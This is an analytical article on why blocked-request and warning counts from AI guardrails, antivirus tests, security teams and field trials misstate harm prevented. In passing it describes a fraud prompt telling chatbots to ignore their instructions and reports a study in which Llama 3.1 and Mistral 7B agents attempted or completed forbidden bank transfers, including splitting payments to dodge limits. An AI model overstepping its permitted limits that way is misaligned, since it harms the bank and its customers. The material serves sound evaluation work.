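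Microsoft presents the chart of blocked requests on Azure's safety dashboard as a way to follow trends in harmful requests. The severity charts beside it include everything the filters flagged. If a customer switched from blocking to annotate-only and users kept making the same requests, the blocked-requests chart would drop to zero while the severity charts could stay the same.

Netskope's dashboard is clearer because it shows blocked and monitored traffic as separate totals, but the company explains those totals less carefully. It calls the number of blocks a "core policy efficacy metric", but also says a high share of blocks indicates that the customer has chosen enforcement over monitoring. Suppose the product flags 200 messages and blocks 50. If the customer changed every policy to "block", all 200 would be blocked, and the share would rise from 25% to 100% with no improvement in the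 product's ability to detect harm. False positives would also raise the total if they were blocked. Netskope's sample data include "green" and "blue" among the most frequently matched keywords, and the company notes that harmless words like these can indicate false positives.

Future AGI's "Blocked" figure counts failed checks, so it can exceed the number of requests the product blocked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests trigger a guardrail, 30 by failing one blocking check and 20 by failing two. "Blocked" would be 70, while "Trigger Rate", which counts requests, would be 5%. Dividing 70 by 1,000 would wrongly suggest that the product blocked 7% of requests. "Warned" also counts checks, so it doesn't show how many people saw a warning.

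Future AGI also lets a customer's staff mark each verdict as correct or mistaken, and summarizes the accuracy of each check. This summary is more useful than a bare total, but staff give feedback only on checks that fired, and they choose which requests to open, so it may give a rough idea of precision but not of recall.

### One prompt, four records

Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example sends the same prompt to four chatbot applications, each set up differently. The prompt tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and then asks for the fake bank messages, and every application's filter classifies it as an attack.

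| Setup | What the log contains | What happens to the prompt | What a careless author might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, set to block | `PROMPT_ATTACK`, `detected: true`, `action: BLOCKED` | The guardrail replaces it with a standard message | "We prevented a fraud." |
| Azure, annotate-only | `jailbreak`, `detected: true`, `filtered: false` | It goes to the model | "Our filter caught an attack before it could do any harm." |
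| Model Armor, through REST | `MATCH_FOUND`, `SUCCESS` | The customer's software decides | "Model Armor successfully sanitized a malicious prompt." |
| Cloudflare, log mode | A prompt-injection match, the action "Log" and the encrypted text | It goes to the application | "Our firewall stopped an injection attack." |

All four logs are evidence that a filter detected an attack, but only the first is evidence that it blocked one. A company that ran all four applications might add up the records and announce that it had stopped four attacks, even though its logs would establish only one block and all four records would come from the same man attempting the same fraud.

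The fraudster may still have failed everywhere. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students ask a model for an offensive joke about Scotsmen. Microsoft notes that the model may hold back on its own even if the content filter doesn't block the reply. A record with "filtered: false" therefore doesn't show that the user got what he wanted. If the model behind the Bedrock guardrail would also have refused, the recorded block made no difference to the bank's customers.

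The careless sentences in the table are invented, and vendors' documentation can't show how often such mistakes appear in real reports or how customers configure the products. Cloudflare recommends starting in log mode, and Netskope calls monitoring typical of early deployment, so detect-only records are probably common in new installations. But Model Armor blocks by default, and none of these vendors says what share of customers only detect or for how long. A company could clarify its own figures by recording with each event whether the product was set to block or only to detect.

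### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Even when a company knows that every recorded block actually happened, the block rate doesn't show how often its guardrail was right. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are attacks. If one blocks only the attacks, and the other lets them all through and blocks 50 ordinary requests, both have a block rate of 5%.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by engineers at Uber to check whether requests and replies fit the purpose of a particular AI agent, such as booking rides. The system records each decision, the version of the policy behind it and the final outcome. The engineers monitor the rates at which it allows and blocks messages, but use them only to find examples worth investigating. These rates, they write, "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative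 rates". Estimating those error rates requires examples with known labels, or a sample that someone has judged independently.

Uber also tests each new policy on a sample of live traffic in shadow mode, its term for detect-only, so engineers can see where it disagrees with the current policy. A disagreement doesn't show which policy is wrong, and both may be wrong where they agree. To measure errors, Pal and colleagues give each unlabelled example to a more capable AI model without revealing the guardrail's decision. The cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, are then judged independently. Without that sample, the researchers would miss mistakes that the model and the guardrail both make. Measured this way, the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions in production and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

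Some rejections involve no judgement about content. Uber's system rejects prompts above a certain length before the guardrail model reads them, to keep the service fast. These rejections affect 2.1% of production traffic, and the engineers monitor them separately. If a dashboard added them to the guardrail's blocks, the total would include many prompts that the guardrail model had not checked.

Many correct blocks also have little to do with harm, because customers can set the guardrail to refuse requests that are merely off-topic. The main test set contains 448 attacks and 444 off-topic messages. The best version caught 97% of attacks and 93.5% of off-topic messages, so nearly half of its correct blocks in such a test would be of off-topic messages. The proportion in live traffic could be very different, and it can't be calculated from a block count alone.

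An error rate depends on what the company counts as an error. The engineers tested 180 messages that combined a legitimate request with something off-topic or malicious, such as a normal booking followed by an instruction to steal data. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. If it should have blocked such messages, it wrongly blocked 3.6% of the messages it should have allowed. If it should have allowed them for the sake of the legitimate part, the same decisions raise that figure to 17.1%.

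## Staged attacks on security products and AI safeguards

In a staged test, the tester makes every attack and keeps a list, so the tester can easily count the misses that logs and dashboards leave out, without searching through live traffic. If a tester sends a chatbot 200 fraudulent requests and the classifier flags 150, the classifier missed 50.

A tester can also check whether an attack would have worked without the safeguard by running it on an unprotected computer. If the attack works there and fails on an otherwise identical protected computer, the safeguard stopped it in the test. But the test can't show how many people would have encountered that attack in ordinary life, whether the attacker would have tried another, or what the attacker would have done after getting in.

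### Antivirus tests

AV-Comparatives, an independent lab, tests antivirus software by visiting dangerous web addresses with it running. For its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026), the lab ran 200 cases from February and March against 20 products. Each address led to malicious software, either directly or through a page that exploited a flaw in the visitor's computer.

AV-Comparatives sorts the results into "blocked", "user-dependent" and "compromised". In a user-dependent case, the user's decision determines the outcome, so the result is closer to a warning than to a block. According to the lab's *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), the testers check whether each threat could alter the test system. This is better evidence than a product's own log entry because it comes from the computer the product was supposed to protect.

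How a test counts user-dependent cases can change a product's score considerably. Suppose a product blocks 180 of the 200 threats, leaves 16 to the user and misses four. It scores 90% if the 16 count as failures, 94% if they earn half credit and 98% if they count as successes. The factsheet charts the three outcomes separately, so readers can see how much of a product's result depends on the user. Only field trials can show how often real users make the right choice.

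The lab examines tens of thousands of malicious addresses a year and discards many of them because they are duplicates, disappear during the test, or turn out not to be clearly malicious. It also discards addresses that rely on flaws already fixed by updates on the test computer, since these couldn't infect it even without antivirus software. In everyday use, a product may well block attacks like these and count them as threats stopped. A block in the lab's test is therefore better evidence of a prevented infection than a block in a customer's log.

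Since the start of 2026, AV-Comparatives has used exactly 100 test cases a month. It tries slightly more, then drops cases that every product detected, starting with the oldest. This makes the products easier to tell apart but lowers their scores a little. The web version of its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) gives the number of cases as 200 in two places and 212 in another, without explaining the difference. If the lab dropped the extra 12 cases this way, a product with four misses would have scored 98.1% with them and 98.0% without them.

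A perfect score doesn't rule out a small miss rate. A product that missed 1.5% of threats like these would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 200. AV-Comparatives cautions that a score of 100% covers only the "widespread malicious samples" in the test and doesn't mean the product will always protect against every threat on the web.

A product that blocked every web page would also score 100%, so the lab tests for false alarms too and lowers the awards of products that raise too many. Seven of the 20 products won the top award for February to May. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed a separate 2026 test, which the lab calls EPR. Both counts depend on the lab's standards, so neither is a block rate.

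### Detection and protection in the ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use. In the ATT&CK Evaluations, its staff imitate known attacker groups on a test network where security companies have set up their products. In December 2025, MITRE (2025) published the results of a round with eleven participants and two scenarios. One was based on Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and the other on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

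MITRE scores detection and protection in separate tests. For detection, it divides each attack into "sub-steps" and grades what the product reported about each. The grades run from "None" to "Technique", the most specific. According to Sophos, one of the participants, "None" means that the attacker's action succeeded and the product raised no alert. A product could earn "Technique" for every sub-step without stopping the attack.

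The protection tests measure how early a product stops an attack. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* explains that MITRE wanted to know whether the product had stopped the intruder before they stole passwords or gained "persistence", the ability to stay in the system. One of the seven tests contained only harmless activity, so any block was a false positive. Three companies, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked something in that test.

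The detection tests also provide unusually direct evidence that alert counts don't measure the number of attacks. All eleven companies faced the same two scenarios. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of detections for each, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester adds that the companies with few alerts didn't necessarily miss more, because they grouped related alerts into single cases. The comparison is imperfect because the companies entered different combinations of products. Still, a customer who switched between these companies could see the number of "threats detected" change greatly even if the attacks stayed the same.

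Vendors then advertised different parts of the results. Sophos announced that it had provided actionable alerts for "100% of sub-steps", while ESET said that its product had "consistently blocked" attacks at the first step. Sophos was describing detection and ESET blocking, so both claims can be true, but a buyer could easily read them as competing results on the same measure. ESET also claimed exceptional protection in "every attack emulation participated in", which counts only the tests it entered. The Sophos figure leaves out the hundreds of alerts and the false positive.

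Several other participants also advertised scores of 100% in particular categories, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). After the previous round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen had warned that companies making such claims were probably showing only favorable results, using settings unrealistic for a customer's network, or treating the exercise as a competition. The possibility of unrealistic settings matters most here, because a product set to react to almost everything will do well against staged attacks, but few customers could work with it every day.

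MITRE dropped one of the seven protection tests because, according to Forrester, legitimate administrative work was too hard to distinguish from malicious actions. In that test, the attacker manipulated the trust between systems that verify users' identities. An action that looks the same from an administrator as from an intruder is a poor test of a product, because blocking it might be a mistake in most real networks, even though the testers knew which actions were theirs and could still have counted misses.

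The results also cover only companies that chose to take part. Nineteen did so in 2024, and Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were among those absent in 2025. They said the programme demanded a lot of resources, which they had decided to use elsewhere. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it would join the 2026 evaluations. But Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that by September CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined the PIVOT programme at SE Labs, a British testing company. MITRE does not rank the participants, and changes in which companies take part would make it hard to rank the market from its results.

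### Testing a security operations centre

An alert does nothing unless someone acts on it. In a large organisation this is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the computer systems and responds to signs of attack. In April 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that many organisations judge these teams by measures that make them worse at it. His blog post was called *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?*

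Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* sets out his reasoning:

- If managers count the tickets that analysts close, or how fast they close them, analysts have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating.
- If managers count detection rules, analysts will write as many as possible, and many of the rules will be useless or produce false alarms.
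- If managers count the volume of logs, the centre will collect data whether or not it helps anyone find an attack.

The last problem seems to be common. In SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, 42% of security operations centres put all their incoming data into a central log system, often with no plan for retrieving or managing it. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* adds that collecting too much can shorten how long a centre keeps the useful data.

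Chismon instead proposes measuring whether the centre detects and responds to attacks in time, usually through "time to detect" and "time to respond". He thinks managers can watch the number of tickets from week to week but shouldn't report it to people outside the team, or arguably even to the analysts. *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC*, a commentary by the consultancy Steelwise, applies the argument to small firms that have no centre of their own and often receive a monthly report from a supplier. If that report counts tickets, alerts and software updates, it measures the supplier's activity but not whether the supplier would notice a real attack.

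A well-defended organisation should rarely have an attacker inside its network, so it may have no real attacks to time. Chismon therefore recommends staging them. In a red team exercise, testers attack in secret, as a real intruder would. In a purple team exercise, testers and defenders work together, which is less realistic but leaves time to try more routes into the network. NCSC's *Adversary simulation* describes red teaming as a test of an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, so a red team exercise tests much more than the security products.

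The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had red teams stage attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported that the teams achieved "domain-level compromise" at both, which broadly means control of the system that manages accounts and permissions across a network. One organisation's operations centre detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the red team still took over its network. The other organisation detected nothing, so its records would have looked cleaner.

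Detection times have a weakness of their own, because an attack that nobody detects has no detection time. Suppose two centres each face ten staged attacks:

| | Attacks detected | Average time to detect | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centre A | 2 | 1 hour | 8 |
| Centre B | 9 | 5 hours | 1 |

Centre A has the better average but is much worse than the other centre. If the attacks had been real, nobody would know about the eight misses. The exercise reveals them, but only if the centre reports the number missed along with the time. Even then, five hours is fast enough only if the attackers need longer than that to do damage. A more useful result would be the share of staged attacks that the centre stopped before the testers reached their goal.

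The case against counting tickets also depends on how much work false alarms cause. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in operations centres and interviewed 21. They confirmed that false alarms were very common and that someone had to check them by hand. But they attributed most of them to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detected the activity they were meant to catch, when that activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool might correctly report a large file transfer at midnight that was only a scheduled backup. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in the title shouldn't be read as a measured error rate.

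Researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which argued that false positives had no significant effect on the work of the centres it considered. Both views may be right, because an experienced analyst can dismiss a familiar backup alarm in seconds, but a real theft of files at midnight would trigger the same alarm. For the 2026 paper, operators assessed a range of alarms and gave reasons for their decisions. A count of closed tickets doesn't show those reasons or whether the decisions were right.

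Security products also look better in tests than in daily use, where harmless activity sets off more alarms. An analyst in a staged exercise may have only a handful of alarms to check, most of them caused by the testers. On an ordinary day, the same analyst has to find one real attack among hundreds of alarms set off by backups and software updates. MITRE's test with only harmless activity partly addresses this problem. A harder test would mix a few attacks into weeks of normal work, and organisations that regularly stage attacks on themselves can come close to this.

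### Attempted and completed violations by AI agents

An AI agent can move money or change files, so a tester can record both what it attempts and what it completes. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank to measure each separately. The bank's rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to avoid the limit. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B the same requests in three setups. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the simulation recorded violations without blocking them, like a guardrail in detect-only mode. In the third, the simulation blocked violations.

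There were 50 requests of each of five types, and none was a deliberate attack. These are the shares of runs with access to the transfer tool in which the model broke the rules or tried to:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

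When limited to text, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral 7B gave such advice for 18% of the requests that needed arithmetic and 18% of the emergencies, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant. For Llama 3.1 at least, testing only its written answers would not have revealed what it did once it could make transfers.

The most striking comparison is for Llama 3.1 on requests that needed arithmetic, where Yu and colleagues report an "attempt rate" of 82% when the simulation blocked violations and an "effect rate" of 41% when it allowed them. They take the gap to mean that enforcement had suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe actions.

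The design doesn't support that interpretation, because the two rates come from separate sets of runs and subtracting one from the other doesn't give a number of blocks. The simulation stopped every prohibited transfer it intercepted when blocking was on and none when it was off, so enforcement can't explain a lower figure in the runs without blocking.

The gap may come from the denominators. Each setup had 50 runs, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which can't be a count of runs. But 41% of the 100 runs with the tool is 41, and 41 of 50 is 82%. The most likely explanation is that the model broke the rules, or tried to, in 41 of 50 runs in both setups, and that the researchers divided the completed violations by all 100 runs, including the 50 with blocking on. That would also explain the combined rate of 82% in the table. If so, the model behaved no differently in the two setups, and the effect rate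 is half the attempt rate only because the researchers turned on blocking for half of the runs.

The distinction between attempts and effects holds despite this problem. If the attempt rate was 82%, the model tried to break the rules in about 41 of the 50 runs with blocking, and it completed none of the transfers. A company that reported only completed violations would report none for this agent, even though the barrier had to stop it in about four of every five runs.

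In those 50 runs the money stayed where it was, so it made no difference to the bank whether the model or the barrier kept it there. It matters once the barrier can fail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes perfect detection, while real systems may catch only some prohibited actions. If a real barrier missed 1% of prohibited transfers, an agent that attempted them in 82% of tasks would complete about 82 in every 10,000 tasks, and one that attempted them in 12% would complete about 12. Both agents would look equally safe in a test that used a perfect barrier and counted only completed violations.

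The percentages are weak evidence about agents in general. The researchers chose requests to put the models under strain, and they expect violations to be rarer in routine use. They tested one task in one simulated bank, and both models were well behind the best ones available by 2026. A company can still use the same method on its own agent by logging each blocked action as an attempt and reporting attempts alongside completed violations.

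### From a test result to live use

AI companies publish safeguard test results in system cards, documents describing a new model's abilities and risks. A percentage in a system card means little unless the reader knows the test set, the denominator and whether the tester counted flags or blocks. Uber's engineers, for example, measured how many attacks their guardrail caught. That can't show how many would have succeeded against the agent without the guardrail.

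A block rate calculated over all attempts can hide a serious weakness on particular tasks. For example, testers might pick 20 harmful tasks and make 50 attempts at each to get a model to help. If the safeguard blocks 990 of the 1,000 attempts, the company can report a block rate of 99%. The ten successful attempts could all be on one task, or they could be on ten different tasks, half of those tested. An attacker needs only one success, so the share of tasks on which the safeguard blocked every attempt, 95% in the first case and 50% in the second, would be a better measure of the danger than the 99%.

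Conversely, a low block rate can understate protection against attacks that need several steps. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) draws on more than 338 million simulated attacks. The 37% is the share of individual actions blocked after an attacker gets into a network, so it doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of attacks succeed. If an attack needs five such actions and the defences have an independent 37% chance of blocking each, they will block at least one in about 90% of attacks. Real defences are not independent, and an attacker whose first method fails can often use another, so the true figure could be far lower. Picus Security sells attack simulations, which gives it an interest in finding gaps, and the large number of simulations doesn't make them typical of real attacks.

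Testers choose the attacks, and the mixture affects the result even when the safeguard stays the same. Take a filter that blocks 99% of familiar attacks and 60% of new ones:

| Attacks | Share that are new | Block rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test set | 50% | 79.5% |
| Live traffic at launch | 5% | 97% |
| Live traffic after attackers adapt | 80% | 68% |

The test understates the filter's performance at launch and overstates it later. A company could honestly report any of these figures, but it would learn more from separate rates for familiar and new attacks, because it could use them to recalculate the overall rate as its traffic changed.

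Attackers also keep trying for longer than many tests allow for. If a filter blocks 95% of single attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who makes ten attempts will get at least one through about 40% of the time. A real attacker would probably succeed more often, because he can learn from each failure, unless the company bans him before his tenth attempt.

Even if the 95% figure held in live use, it would not be the share of harm prevented, because some blocked users would later succeed with another company's chatbot. Tests of the company's own system can't measure how many.

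## Field studies that compare people with and without a safeguard

Field studies follow real people at work or online, so they can capture some of what staged tests miss. The most useful ones also follow people without the safeguard, whose outcomes are an estimate of what would have happened to the protected people without it. Suppose 14% of unprotected people fall for a scam in a year, compared with 12% of protected people. The safeguard then kept about two people in every hundred from being scammed, even if it logged a warning for all hundred.

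The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have fared equally well without the safeguard. Random assignment is the best way to achieve this because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. In matching, researchers instead compare protected people with unprotected people who resemble them in job, past behaviour or anything else on record. If careful people are more likely to choose the safeguard and nobody measured carefulness, researchers who use matching will attribute some of the benefit of being careful to the safeguard.

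The bias in these comparisons can be large. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails, harmless imitations of the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of one such programme, covering 19,341 employees of a large university. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the training page, 20% clicked on the next email too, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. The trained employees were the ones who had just fallen for an email, so the gap does not show that the training doubled the risk.

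Hydari and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each employee was to click, given that person's history, and giving more weight to those who had behaved unexpectedly. With a further correction for lasting differences between employees, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 7, and in other versions of the analysis it was as low as 1.4. They couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having clicked, because everyone who clicked saw a training page.

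### A trial of phishing training

UC San Diego Health avoided this problem by leaving some staff untrained. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports results for 19,789 employees, who received simulated phishing emails for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

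The organisation used ten different emails. These are the shares of employees who clicked on five of them, with a simple average for the four trained groups:

| Subject of the email | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.88% |
| Problem with a login | 3.44% | 1.13% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.63% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 18.27% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 30.75% |
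| Average of all ten | 13.76% | 12.04% |

The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but small. If 10,000 employees each received one of these emails, training would prevent about 170 clicks, and about 1,200 employees would still click.

Completion figures would have looked far more impressive. Employees in the trained groups opened a training page 15,332 times and completed about 24% of these sessions, or roughly 3,700. On average, 83.7% of employees were also up to date with a compulsory annual course. A security team could truthfully report both figures to its board, but Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the annual course and whether they clicked. More than half of the sessions on the training pages lasted less than ten seconds.

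Without an untrained group for comparison, the board could also have wrongly credited the training for a falling click rate. If the organisation had sent everyone the vacation email first and the Outlook email last, the click rate would have fallen from 31% to under 2% even among employees who had received no training.

Random assignment guards against selection bias only when comparing the assigned groups. Employees who had completed an interactive session were about 19% less likely to click later than those who had not, but they had chosen to complete it. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed a static session did no better than those who hadn't, and take this as some evidence that the interactive version taught them something. This assumes that the same sorts of people completed both, which may be wrong because the interactive version required answering every question, and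 that probably put off all but the most conscientious.

The untrained employees may also have learned a little from the error page, which would make the training look slightly less effective than it was. More importantly, the trial measured clicks, which do not always lead to stolen passwords.

Other trials give little reason to expect a larger benefit. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), only half of the participants saw a training page after clicking on a phishing email. The training didn't help. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and Jost found a benefit, but attributed it to the regular reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the training material.

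### What a million browser warnings mean

Warnings are easier to study in the field than training, because the browser can record what each person does next. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, and covered 25.4 million warnings. Some warned of malicious software and some of phishing. The rest were certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied about tenfold:

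| Warning | Clicked through | Continued, per million warnings | Turned back, per million warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefox, malicious software | 7.2% | 72,000 | 928,000 |
| Firefox, phishing | 9.1% | 91,000 | 909,000 |
| Chrome, phishing | 18.0% | 180,000 | 820,000 |
| Chrome, malicious software | 23.2% | 232,000 | 768,000 |
| Firefox, certificate | 33.0% | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Chrome, certificate | 70.2% | 702,000 | 298,000 |

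"One million warnings shown" could therefore mean that people turned back 928,000 times or 298,000 times. The same uncertainty affects the "user-dependent" results in antivirus tests.

Even the number who turned back doesn't measure harms prevented. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, but a badly configured server can set off a certificate warning just as an attack can, so many of the 298,000 may have turned back from a harmless site. The study also had no group without warnings, so it can't show how many people would have noticed a phishing page on their own before typing a password.

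The gap between the browsers is also hard to interpret. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. People also choose their own browser, so Chrome users may be more willing to take risks. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings also varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week while the warning stayed the same.

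### Newer evidence on warnings

Some of the largest recent field studies concern searches for child sexual abuse material. Google shows a warning above the results of these searches, which numbered about 20 million a month in late 2024. In February 2025 it replaced a message about how to report illegal material with one about the consequences of searching for it and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change among people who got the new message with the change over the same period among people who didn't, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. The new message reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points.

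The 20 million are queries, including some from people looking for news stories, while the 3.8 points refer to what happened later in a session, so multiplying the two doesn't show that 760,000 searches were prevented each month. The study also can't show whether people searched elsewhere. Still, it is much better evidence than a count of warnings, because it estimates what people would have done had Google kept the old message.

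A second study, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), was run with Ahmia, a dark web search engine that blocks searches for abuse material and shows a warning with a link to a self-help programme. Ahmia showed 3.1 million warnings over 140 days. Halfway through, the researchers introduced nine new messages on a redesigned page, and the share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. But they found no detectable change in the share of searches that triggered a warning.

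On every tenth day of the campaign, Ahmia chose among the nine messages at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of the wording from that of the new layout. A neutral message that only described the programme got clicks 12.17% of the time on those days, so about half of the improvement probably came from the layout. The best message, which stressed the harm to children, did clearly better than the neutral one.

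By contrast, Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports two years of results from a charity's work with technology companies, but there was no comparison group. The 70 million figure is the number of warnings shown. About 683,000 people clicked through to the charity's support service, roughly one for every hundred warnings, and this may have done a great deal of good. It is unclear from the word "intercepted" how many of the others stopped searching. Some people may also have received many warnings.

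Even when most users stop searching after a warning, the warning may not be the reason. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe an evaluation on the pornography site Pornhub, where 82% of the 2.8 million users who saw a warning and a chatbot did not search for abuse material again in that session. We can't tell how many of them the warning stopped without knowing what share would have searched only once anyway.

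The evidence on scam warnings is thinner and comes from staged experiments. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 30 people who received one warning about a scam were slightly more suspicious than 30 who received none, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect.

Software agents make the comparison easier because researchers can give the same agent the same task with and without a warning, which they can't do with a person. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested three AI models this way as they used websites on a user's behalf. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check before paying or sharing details reduced deception by 24 percentage points, but it also reduced completed tasks on legitimate websites by 3 points. If one site in a hundred were a scam, an agent with the warning that visited 10,000 sites would be deceived 24 fewer times and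 fail at about 300 more legitimate tasks. The warning might still be worthwhile, since a failed purchase usually costs much less than a stolen card number.

### Stripe's holdback

Blocks are harder to evaluate than warnings because nobody sees what would have happened without them. *How we built it*, by the payments company Stripe, puts fraud at around one in 1,000 payments and says that Stripe's fraud model, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, that means about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. On these rounded figures, even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes that cost shops sales.

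Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe uses a holdback of payments, rather than people, to estimate how many of the payments it blocks would have been fraudulent. A model scores each payment, and Stripe might block everything above 50. Stripe lets a small random share of the payments marked for blocking go through, and waits to see whether the cardholders dispute them as fraud.

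In his example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5% of them through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 turn out to be fraud. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraud, a precision of 80%. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through as usual. The model caught 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

Letting the same share through at every score is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud and there is little to learn from it. Stripe lets through more of the borderline payments and very few of the obvious ones. It then has to weight each payment by one divided by its probability of getting through:

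Share of blocks that were right = Σᵢ (fᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ (1 / pᵢ)

The sums cover the payments marked for blocking that Stripe let through. For each one, *p* is the probability with which Stripe let it through, and *f* is 1 if it was fraud and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the model marks 10,000 payments:

| Score | Marked for blocking | Probability of getting through | Let through | Fraud among these | Weight | Estimated fraud |
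|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51–80 | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 81–100 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 36 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 640 | 336 | | 6,600 |

The model was right about 66% of the time. Without the weights, the figure would be 52.5% (336 of 640), because the holdback contains far more of the doubtful payments. The method resembles the weighting that Hydari and colleagues used, but has the great advantage that Stripe sets the probabilities itself instead of having to estimate them.

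Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more fraud among the 40 high-scoring payments would add 100 to the total. When Manapat and his colleagues first tracked their model over time, the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very high weight entered or left the 90-day window. Retries are also a problem, because a fraudster may try one card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends treating the whole checkout session as one event and allowing either all of its attempts or none.

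Using a holdback comes closer to measuring prevention than having reviewers label blocked payments, because a payment in the holdback still has to get past the bank and any other protection. If the bank stops it, no fraud follows, so blocking that payment isn't counted as preventing fraud. But the method doesn't account for fraudsters who move to sites that Stripe doesn't serve, or those whom Radar deters from trying at all.

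### Microsoft's estimate without random assignment

A Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), found that multi-factor authentication reduced risk by 99%, though the safeguard was not randomly assigned. The study covered business accounts from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity to identify those attackers had taken over. Because they could review only a fraction, the researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate the total number of compromises.

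| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compromised accounts that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated total for each confirmed case | 39 | 466 |
| Share of all accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

Dividing the totals by the shares implies about 750 million accounts with the safeguard and 700 million without it. Since the groups were similar in size, the confirmed cases alone suggest that protected accounts had about 91% less risk. Meyer and colleagues published a figure of 99.22% because they multiplied the unprotected cases by 466 and the protected ones by only 39. They estimated, in effect, that the specialists had found a far larger share of the compromises among protected accounts. That is possible, but they don't explain it. The difference matters because the remaining risk would be about twelve times as high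 at 91% as at 99.22%.

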